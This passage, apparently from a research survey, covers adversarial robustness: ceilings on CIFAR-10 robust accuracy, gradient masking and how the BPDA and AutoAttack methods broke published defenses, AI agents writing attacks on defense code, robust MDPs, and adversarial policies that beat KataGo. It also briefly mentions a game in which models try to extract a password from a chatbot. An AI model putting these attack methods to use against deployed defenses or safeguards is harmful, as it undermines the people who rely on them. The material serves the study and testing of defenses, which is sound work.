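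The formula indicated that the previous record model was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous record model. The new record model has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats.

The ceiling is much less certain than these short-range predictions. It is extrapolated from about $10^8$ parameters and images to $10^{13}$, and it assumes perfect generated data, which nobody has produced. An alternative formula that treats image quality differently gives an irreducible loss of 0.52, which would mean a ceiling of about 87%. Both formulas describe one family of networks trained with one method, so a better method could have a different limit.

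### Images that no longer match their labels

A ceiling below 100% could be an artefact of the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues examined the images. AutoAttack had fooled their record model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the group and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people also classified the originals.

The people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images, roughly 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the originals. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. But the attack did not cause all of their errors, because they also mislabelled about a tenth of the originals in this difficult group.

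To identify images that the attack had spoiled, the researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. Of these, 61% showed no clear object. The attack made the other 39% look like a different class, such as a horse that looks like a dog, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

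This undermines robust accuracy as a target, because the measure is meaningful only if a change of 8/255 can't alter what an image shows. When it can, a model that labels the changed image as people would is marked wrong, and scoring 100% would require it to answer "horse" for an image that people see as a dog.

Removing the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap between the model and people stays at about 17 points. The invalid images are therefore one reason not to expect 100%, but they don't explain why the model does so much worse than people.

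There are reasons to be cautious about the exact percentages. All three people worked on the project and knew the dataset well. The attack targeted the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people resist attacks designed for humans. Earlier research also found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the number of invalid CIFAR-10 images may rise as models improve.

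### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* compares 186 of them with ordinary classifiers, including ordinary versions of the same architecture where published figures exist. For the three tests that limit the change to each pixel, the average results are:

| Test | Accuracy of robust models | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
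|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is the fairest measure of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, though it includes only ten models for CIFAR-100. The averages also include many old models. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 average 93.65%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. That is still a large difference, because they misclassify about 6.4% of images and the best ordinary model misclassifies about 0.5%.

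Researchers disagree about whether making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy. *VanillaBench* cites a 2019 theoretical argument by Tsipras and colleagues that it must. The two goals can conflict. If a photograph of a cat and one of a dog differed by at most 10/255 in every pixel, an ordinary classifier could get both right, but no classifier could be robust on both because their 8/255 boxes would overlap. Clarysse and colleagues note that several of the theoretical results, including that of Tsipras and colleagues, concern settings like this, where the classes overlap or the attack can change the true class.

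*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in real image datasets, images from different classes are usually much further apart than the attacker can move them. A classifier that is both accurate and robust should therefore exist, and the paper concludes that the trade-off between the two is "not intrinsic". The measurements cover only the images in the datasets, so rare close pairs could exist elsewhere. Li and colleagues add that such a classifier might need an impractically large network, and Prach and Lampert add that learning it might take too much data.

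The altered horse that looks like a dog shows that an attacker's changes can make people see a different class, but it doesn't prove that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. For that, an unaltered dog picture would have to lie within the attacker's reach of the horse, or the boxes of allowed changes around the two pictures would have to overlap. Otherwise, a classifier could in principle label every original correctly and meet the formal definition of robustness by still calling the altered horse a horse, even though people would see a dog.

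The leaderboard offers some evidence that the loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training isn't fixed. Mądry and colleagues' model gets 87.14% of unaltered images right, and the 2024 leader gets 93.68%, so ordinary and robust accuracy have risen together. At any given time, though, there is still a trade-off between them. One 2024 system that combines a robust network with an ordinary one reaches 95.19% on unaltered images, but its robust accuracy is four points below the leader's.

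## How often do apparently robust models fail against a new attack?

The robust accuracies on RobustBench are upper bounds, so a better attack could lower any of them. Researchers have repeatedly re-tested published defenses for image classifiers, and most of the defenses they examined closely lost much or all of their claimed robustness. Plain adversarial training is the main exception. Mądry and colleagues' model has lost less than two points of robust accuracy since 2017, but this holds only for the kind of image change it was trained against.

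### Stopping the attack without removing the failures

A defense can make the gradients that PGD follows useless and leave every failing input in place, which researchers call gradient masking.

Suppose a classifier takes a single pixel $x$ as input and is right whenever the score $0.625 - x$ is positive. At $x = 0.60$ the score is 0.025, so the classifier is right. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can follow the slope up to 0.631, where the score is −0.006 and the classifier is wrong. If the defender first rounds the pixel to two decimal places, the classifier is still wrong at 0.631, which rounds to 0.63. But the gradient is now zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in $x$ almost never changes the rounded value, so PGD stays wherever it starts. Someone who tested this defense only with PGD would probably call it robust.

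The attacker can get around the rounding by using it to compute the classifier's output, but ignoring it when computing the gradient. The slope is then −1 again, and the attack reaches 0.631. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this trick backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They found three ways in which defenses mask gradients:

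| What spoils the gradient | Example | How the attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no useful slope | Turning each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Use a smooth stand-in for the step when computing the gradient |
| Randomness | Resizing and padding the image at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A very long computation, along which gradients vanish or explode | Cleaning the image with a generative model | Use a stand-in, or search only among images that the cleaning leaves unchanged |

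Gradient masking can also be accidental. One published defense passed its scores through $\log(\exp(y))$, which equals $y$ but made the computed gradients unstable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke the defense by deleting that step. Adversarial training can also cause gradient masking, as when networks trained on FGSM examples resisted FGSM but failed completely against PGD.

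### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker who knows the whole network, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Some of the drops were:

| Defense | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
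|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (pixels as ones and zeros) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend (cleaning with a generative model) | 46% | 9% |

The other two defenses were forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held. Mądry and colleagues' model kept an accuracy of 47%. The other model kept 15% at about half the usual budget, but the accuracy claimed for it was only 16%.

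Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from roughly 50% to 30%. The encoding weakened the attack used in training, so the model learned to resist a weaker one.

The defenders' own results had contained a warning. Adversarial examples made for a different network cut the combined defense's accuracy to 67%, while the attack that used the defense's own gradients left it at 80%. Knowing more about a network should never make an attack weaker. Athalye and colleagues list this among five signs of gradient masking. The other four are that one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, random sampling finds failures that gradient attacks miss, larger budgets don't help, and even unlimited budgets leave some images correctly classified. However, a defense can mask gradients without showing any of these signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False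 Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticize researchers who had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test.

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive attack, meaning one their creators had designed to break that particular defense. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen of these defenses from leading conferences and broke them all with existing tools. They chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for defenses in general, but they didn't leave out any that withstood their attacks.

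One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its creators designed it to destroy gradients. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the loss jumps up and down, and the slope at one point does not predict the slope nearby. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around the image. With adversarial training, k-WTA had a claimed accuracy of 50.0%, which 100 steps of the new attack reduced to 0.16%.

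Another defense tried to detect attacks by adding noise to each image and rejecting the image if its class scores changed too much, because ordinary attacks produce images that are either unusually sensitive to noise or classified with unusually high confidence. Its paper claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that rate to zero by altering images so that their scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, and by adjusting the attack for the noise. A third defense was so random that it misclassified *unaltered* images 5–10% of the time, which meant an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defense misclassified it.

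### What AutoAttack fixed

Many of the early failures happened because the people who proposed a defense also chose the settings of the attack used to test it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which is designed to run without anyone choosing its settings.

Its first component is APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.

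The second is a better loss. Suppose the correct class has a score of 300 and the next two have 100 and 50. The probability of the strongest wrong class is then about $10^{-87}$, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient of cross-entropy is exactly zero. Croce and Hein's alternative is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Here it equals $-200/250 = -0.8$. Dividing every score by 100 leaves it at −0.8, so a network can't escape the attack just by being extremely confident.

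AutoAttack runs APGD with both losses, then an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and then Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Each attack only has to try the images that the earlier ones failed on. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

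AutoAttack is meant as a minimal test, and it can't reliably judge whole families of defense. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore excludes from its leaderboard models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimization loop on each image. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2% after the gradient attacks, since this suggests gradient masking.

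### Add-ons and plain adversarial training

Some defenses that are eligible for the leaderboard still look better under AutoAttack than they are. RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved alongside the AutoAttack score. These are the largest differences on CIFAR-10:

| Defense | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Same network without the add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the 2024 leader | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
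| MeanSparse, added to a 2023 model | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable neural ODE, added to a 2021 model | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-WTA | 18.50% | 7.40% | not listed |

MeanSparse, a neural ODE block and k-WTA each seemed to improve an adversarially trained model, but under a better attack each left the model slightly less robust than before. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, and an attack using APGD with BPDA eliminated its apparent gain. The neural ODE block is supposed to settle into a stable state. Attackers defeated it by making adversarial examples for the original network, without the block, and using them on the defended one. The adversarially trained version of k-WTA had a claimed robustness of 52.4%, but restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once was enough to remove the apparent gain.

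A stronger test barely lowers the robust accuracy of plain adversarially trained models. Two large ones fell from 66.58% to 66.56% and from 65.88% to 65.87%, and the largest such drop on the CIFAR-10 table is 0.13 points. The CIFAR-100 table on RobustBench has the same pattern. MeanSparse drops from 44.78% to 42.25%, while the model it builds on drops from 42.67% to 42.66%.

Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the small drop for Mądry and colleagues' model, though it could explain small drops for other models. Researchers routinely use Mądry and colleagues' model to test new attacks, and its score has fallen only from the 45.8% they reported in 2017 to 44.04% now. At the time of the RobustBench paper, the best attack on it beat the second-best by 0.03 points. When many different attacks stop at nearly the same number, the true figure may well be close to it, although no proof rules out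 a much lower one.

The long list of broken defenses is poor evidence against adversarial training. Most of those defenses made failures harder to find, whereas adversarial training removes some of them, and new attacks haven't brought them back. However, one of the thirteen defenses broken in 2020 was a variant called asymmetrical adversarial training. And although the measured robustness of Mądry and colleagues' model has held up, the model still fails on more than half of the test images under the best known attack.

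### Changes that the training did not cover

All these scores assume that the attacker keeps the change to each pixel within the limit used in training. An attacker might instead change a few pixels a lot. Researchers define such limits with norms, which measure the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs.

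Maini, Wong and Kolter use budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 for these three norms on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. None of the resulting sets of allowed changes contains another. Moving all 3,072 values in an image by 0.03 is within the first budget, but the changes add up to about 92, far over the third budget of 12. Moving a single value by 0.5 is within the second and third budgets but far outside the first.

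A linear classifier shows why robustness need not carry over. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can shift its score by the budget times $\sum_i |w_i|$, as before. For an $\ell_2$ attack the second factor is $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, and for an $\ell_1$ attack it is the single largest $|w_i|$. Compare two classifiers that both have a margin of 0.8 on some image:

| Attack | Shift with 100 weights of 0.1 | Shift with 3,072 weights of 0.01 |
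|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| $\ell_1$, budget 12 | 1.20 | 0.12 |

The classifier with few large weights fails only against the $\ell_1$ attack, and the one with many small weights fails only against the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours a few large weights and so leaves the classifier vulnerable to $\ell_1$ attacks.

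Deep networks show the same weakness. Maini and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network against each norm and tested all of them against all three, using many attacks with ten restarts:

| Trained against | $\ell_\infty$ attacks | $\ell_2$ attacks | $\ell_1$ attacks | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| $\ell_2$ | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
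| $\ell_1$ | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Some robustness carries over between norms, especially from $\ell_\infty$ to $\ell_2$, but the $\ell_\infty$ network lost more than two thirds of its robust accuracy when the attacker could choose the norm. On MNIST the drop was much larger, from 90.3% to 3.7%. The network trained against $\ell_1$ attacks is another case of masking. It did reasonably well against the gradient attack used in its training, but its accuracy collapsed against attacks that use only the predicted label.

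The trainer can include all three sets in the inner problem, so the attacker may use any change that at least one of them allows. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this in 2019, both of which run a separate PGD attack for each norm. The "max" strategy trains on whichever result has the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. Maini and colleagues choose between the norms at every step of a single attack. They try one step for each norm, project each result back into its own set, and continue from the one with the highest loss.

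| Training on all three sets | Unaltered images | $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Max" | 81.0% | 44.9% | 34.9% |
| "Avg" | 84.6% | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| Choice at every step | 81.1% | 48.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with training against $\ell_\infty$ alone, their method triples accuracy against the worst of the three and loses only 2.7 points against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. But each extra set adds roughly as much computation as another attack, and the trainer has to list the sets in advance. In a 2026 survey of defenses, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still lists the lack of transfer between kinds of attack among the method's main limitations.

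Image changes that nobody has optimized to fool a model are less of a problem. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy also tended to classify more images correctly after common forms of corruption, even though they had not been trained on those corruptions.

### Agents that write the attacks

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the design of adaptive attacks, a year after Tramèr and colleagues wrote that such attacks "cannot be automated". Their method searches through combinations of known building blocks, such as different losses and ways to approximate a gradient. In tests on 24 defenses, it found 3.0–50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten models and did about as well or slightly better on the rest.

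Language models can now read a defense's code and write the attack themselves. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected 51 working implementations of published defenses and 24 tidier versions written as exercises for students. The AI agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and it succeeds if it cuts the defense's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images. The best agent in the first version of the study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got this far on the 51 published defenses:

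| Stage | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Ran the defense correctly | 31 |
| Obtained usable gradients | 22 |
| Made a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Made a multi-step attack work | 11 |

Twenty defenses survived because the agent couldn't get them running properly, so their survival isn't evidence that they are robust. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library. In the final version of the study by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), an agent using Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses. Several agents together broke 37% of the published defenses and 87% of the student exercises. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these rates are probably well below what is possible now. For example, an agent described in *Claudini* (2026) invented attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods against language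 models.

The success rule can count a model as broken even if the attack exposed no new weakness. AutoAttack leaves Mądry and colleagues' model with 44.04% accuracy, just above half of its 87.14% on unaltered images, so it would narrowly count as unbroken. A slightly weaker adversarially trained model on RobustBench, with 86.11% on unaltered images and 41.47% under AutoAttack, would count as broken. The benchmark that uses this rule also includes only one or a few versions of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the others. Its success rates therefore mostly concern other kinds of defense.

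Even early agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke six of the 51 defenses at a cost of $0.51 per defense, or a little over $4 per success, counting failed attempts. Defenders can run the same agents before they publish, which should catch many cases of gradient masking. But a successful attack only shows that the defense doesn't work. Defenders still have to train the model to make it robust, and the CIFAR-10 record holder took more than $10^{21}$ operations to train.

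## What changes when the system acts over many steps?

An image classifier gives one answer per image. A game-playing program or a robot makes a long series of choices, and each one affects the situations it meets later. The system's parameters define a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An attacker looks for a way of playing that makes this policy do badly, while the trainer needs a policy that does well over the whole course of play, whatever the attacker does. For small problems, a trainer can find such a policy and prove that it is the best. Nobody can do this for a game as large as Go, and the best Go programs have lost to opponents that amateurs can beat.

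### Worst cases, one state at a time

The standard model of a system that acts over many steps is the Markov decision process (MDP). In each state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, moves to a new state $s'$ with some probability, and receives a reward $r$. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. In a *robust* MDP, an adversary picks the transition probabilities from an allowed set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2010) builds this set from past observations so that it contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. With at least that confidence, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) will do no worse than its worst case over the set.

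Let $v(s)$ be the best return the agent can guarantee from state $s$. If the adversary can choose separately in each state, $v$ solves the robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi_s} \min_{P_s} \sum_{a} \pi_s(a) \sum_{s'} P_s(s' \mid a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\right].$$

Here $\pi_s$ gives the agent's action probabilities in state $s$, and $P_s$ gives the adversary's transition probabilities there. The equation replaces one large problem over whole courses of play with a small min-max problem in each state. This works because the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere, so it can choose the worst case in every state at once. To solve the equation, the trainer starts from any guess for $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side, evaluated at the current guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma =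 0.99$, making the error 1,000 times smaller takes up to about 690 rounds.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two states, which we can picture as being outside or inside a building. Inside, the agent earns 1 at every step forever. With a discount factor of $\gamma = ½$, these rewards are worth $1 + ½ + ¼ + \dots = 2$. Outside, the agent tries one of two doors at each step. The left door opens with probability $p$ and the right door with probability $1-p$, and entering by the right door earns a bonus of 1. The adversary chooses $p$.

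Getting in by the left door is worth $½ \times 2 = 1$, and by the right door $1 + 1 = 2$. Let $x$ be the probability that the agent tries the left door, and $v$ the value of being outside. The worst $p$ is always 0 or 1, so the equation becomes

$$v = \max_x \min\left\{x + (1-x)\tfrac{v}{2},\;\; 2(1-x) + x\,\tfrac{v}{2}\right\}.$$

In the first term the adversary has locked the right door, and in the second the left. Starting from $v = 0$, the calculation runs as follows:

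| Round | Old $v$ | Best $x$ | New $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.714 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.728 | 0.838 |
| 4 | 0.838 | 0.731 | 0.844 |
| Limit | 0.845 | 0.732 | 0.845 |

An agent that always tries the same door gets nothing, because the attacker locks it. The best agent tries the left door with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, or about 73%. Attacking a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. If the agent picks a door by tossing a coin, the attacker only has to compare the 1.33 the agent gets when the left door is locked with the 0.67 it gets when the right one is.

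Grand-Clément proves that if the adversary's allowed set in each state is also convex (and closed), it doesn't matter which side moves first, as in the minimax theorem. That theorem doesn't apply directly to the return over a whole course of play, because the return isn't convex-concave. But it does apply within each state when $v$ is held fixed, because the problem there is linear in each side's choice.

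### Memory and linked states

An agent that acts repeatedly can also learn about its adversary. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons every second step, and the adversary decides at the start which button always gives a reward of 1 and which gives nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent without memory can do no better than choose at random each time, for an expected return of 2.37. An agent that remembers its first result knows which button to press from then on, which raises the expected return to 4.29. Memory no longer helps if the adversary can also make each button give the reward at random half the time. Any convex set of adversary options that includes the original two also includes this one, so memory doesn't help in this example when the set is convex.

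The robust Bellman equation fails when one choice by the adversary affects several states. Suppose the agent starts in state A or B with equal probability and earns $p$ in A and $1-p$ in B, where the adversary chooses $p$ between 0 and 1. The expected reward is ½ whatever $p$ is, but a state-by-state calculation uses $p = 0$ in A and $p = 1$ in B and arrives at 0. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) contains a kind of converse: whenever the state-by-state method works, some uncertainty set in which the adversary chooses separately for each state gives the same answers.

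When the adversary's choices in different states are linked, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. One proof uses a map of $n$ towns connected by one-way roads. The agent makes no decisions and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must also add up to 1, which links the choices across towns. The adversary tries to keep the agent away from home as much as possible. The average time between visits home can't exceed $n$ steps, and the adversary does best if every trip takes exactly $n$. That is possible only if some route visits every town once before returning home, and deciding whether such a route exists is NP-complete. Wiesemann and colleagues proved in 2013 that finding the best policy is also NP-hard for general sets of transition probabilities.

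### Beating one policy or solving the game

Once the trainer freezes a policy, the agent becomes part of the adversary's environment. If the adversary chooses separately in each state, finding the worst case means solving an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are the adversary's choices. Suilen and Pérez (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that this takes polynomial time when the adversary can choose separately for each state *and* action, from sets described by linear inequalities.

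For these problems, the gap between attacker and trainer is much smaller than the one Marro and Lombardi found for networks. The trainer's question is in NP because we can check whether a given policy is good enough by efficiently computing its worst case. If the discount factor is fixed, finding the best policy also takes polynomial time. Otherwise, the problem is at least as hard as solving parity games, which are two-player games on graphs for which nobody has published a polynomial-time method.

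However, all these methods need a value for every state, and Go has about $10^{172}$ states. An attacker can still use reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, because learning to beat a frozen opponent is an ordinary learning problem. The exploitability of the frozen opponent's policy is how much more the best possible attacker gets against it than against perfect play. Any attacker that beats the policy gives a lower bound on its exploitability. The trainer would have to solve the game to bring exploitability to zero.

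Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, adapts adversarial training to systems that act over many steps. In their simulated walking and balancing tasks, a second policy learned to push the robot with well-aimed forces. They alternated between training the robot against a fixed adversary and training the adversary against a fixed robot. The method requires simulated play for both sides. When the policies are neural networks, it gives no guarantees about the final policy, which may resist only the adversaries it trained against recently.

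Double-oracle methods deal with that forgetting by keeping every opponent. Each side has a list of policies. In each round, the trainer solves the game restricted to mixtures of the listed policies, then finds each side's best reply to the other's mixture and adds it to that side's list. In rock-paper-scissors, if both lists start with only rock, the first reply is paper. The solution of the two-move game is to play paper, so the next reply is scissors. With all three listed, the solution is to play each a third of the time, and no reply does better, so the method stops.

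In a finite game with exact best replies, the procedure stops only when neither side can be exploited. But the lists of policies may have to grow very long first. With 100 decision points and two options at each, there are about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies. In large games, finding each best reply takes a full run of reinforcement learning, and the result is only approximate, so the procedure can stop while one side can still be exploited.

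### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. They score by surrounding territory, and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search looks ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches per move.

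Idealized forms of self-play converge to a policy that nobody can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how close KataGo had come to this. They froze KataGo and trained a new program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the weights or gradients. It learned only from its own moves, first against older versions of KataGo that searched less, then against stronger ones as it improved.

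Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 0.13% of the compute they estimated was used to train KataGo. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The rule worked, so they trained another adversary against the patched program.

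This adversary found a different weakness. It lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a ring, then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Against the unpatched version, the adversary won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million visits.

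The adversary isn't good at Go and loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo. Human experts can also learn the ring attack and use it to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs.

### Three defenses

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness and trained new adversaries against each.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. A year later, KataGo no longer lost to the original ring adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained two new adversaries. One used a ring again. The other used a "gift attack", which got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. The developer added examples of both attacks to the training.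 By May 2024, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero. But another 293 GPU-days of training, starting from an older adversary, produced a new attack that worked by using a larger ring.

For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the new KataGo. For the third defense, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

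| Defense | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attack wins | Attacker's training, as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
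| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | New ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so high because its training took only 563 GPU-days, while the attacker's total includes the 2,223 GPU-days already used for the original adversary. Adapting that adversary took about 410 more. Even without adaptation, it won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

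The defenses did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. But that low win rate is weak evidence of robustness, because the last adversary in the series won 59% at the same setting. Progress in training an attack is also hard to predict. The original adversary barely improved for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

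The nine rounds also seem to have made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play. The original KataGo beat the defended version in 66% of games when each used 4,096 visits.

### Cheap repairs that don't carry over

Most of the defender's total compute went into learning to play superhuman Go, so the last column of the table doesn't compare the compute needed for attack and repair. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo against the attacks took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114. Finding the next exploit therefore took about 18 times as much compute as removing a known one.

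The repairs also lasted. Each new version of KataGo still beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games against them. Every attack in the table except the gift is a ring attack, and these vary in the size of the ring, its position or the shape of the stones inside. An amateur who knows how to answer one can answer them all, but KataGo lacked a general understanding of rings and had to learn each variation more or less separately.

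The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program whose only opponent shares its blind spot never loses games over it. They didn't test this directly, and adding games against ring-building adversaries wasn't enough to fix the problem.

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) suggests that patching loopholes may be easier than inventing attacks, but its defenses were tested against attackers fixed in advance. In its password game, language models write programs that try to extract a password from a chatbot, and others that protect the password while still answering harmless questions. Within ten rounds, the new defenses stopped all 18 test attackers. This doesn't show whether they would stop a new attacker trained against them, since KataGo also learned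 to beat every fixed attacker but lost to the next one trained against it.

### What Go leaves open

Go avoids several of the problems that complicate the results for images. The attacker can only make legal moves, so there is no arbitrary budget like 8/255. The score determines who won, whereas an altered photograph may no longer match its label. Playing well and being robust don't inherently conflict, because perfect play is both. KataGo still wasn't robust, even with a clear task and an exact score, so the failures of image classifiers can't all come from badly chosen budgets or ambiguous labels.

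It is less clear how far the result extends to systems trained in other ways. KataGo learned only from games against itself, whereas most people who learn Go pick up the idea of a ring from other players. A system trained on human examples might not have this kind of blind spot, though it could have others.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest double-oracle training and the method behind DeepNash as promising defenses, but they did not test them. DeepNash approximates unexploitable play in Stratego, a board game with a far larger game tree than Go. Finding attacks with less computation would help the defender too, because the search for new exploits took up nearly all the computation in the nine rounds, and KataGo might need many more examples before it learned the general idea.

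All the adversaries also trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, so they could repeat the same trick over thousands of games while KataGo learned nothing from its losses. An opponent that changed during their training would be harder to exploit, just as the agent with two buttons did better once it could remember what had happened.

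## What failures remain in language models after adversarial training?

Adversarial training makes language models far more resistant to the attacks they trained on and to similar ones. Developers' tests in 2026 still found attacks that worked, with success rates ranging from less than one in a thousand attempts to more than one in ten. Other failures may be too rare for any practical test to reveal, or may occur only on inputs that the trainer can't write.

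### What changes from images

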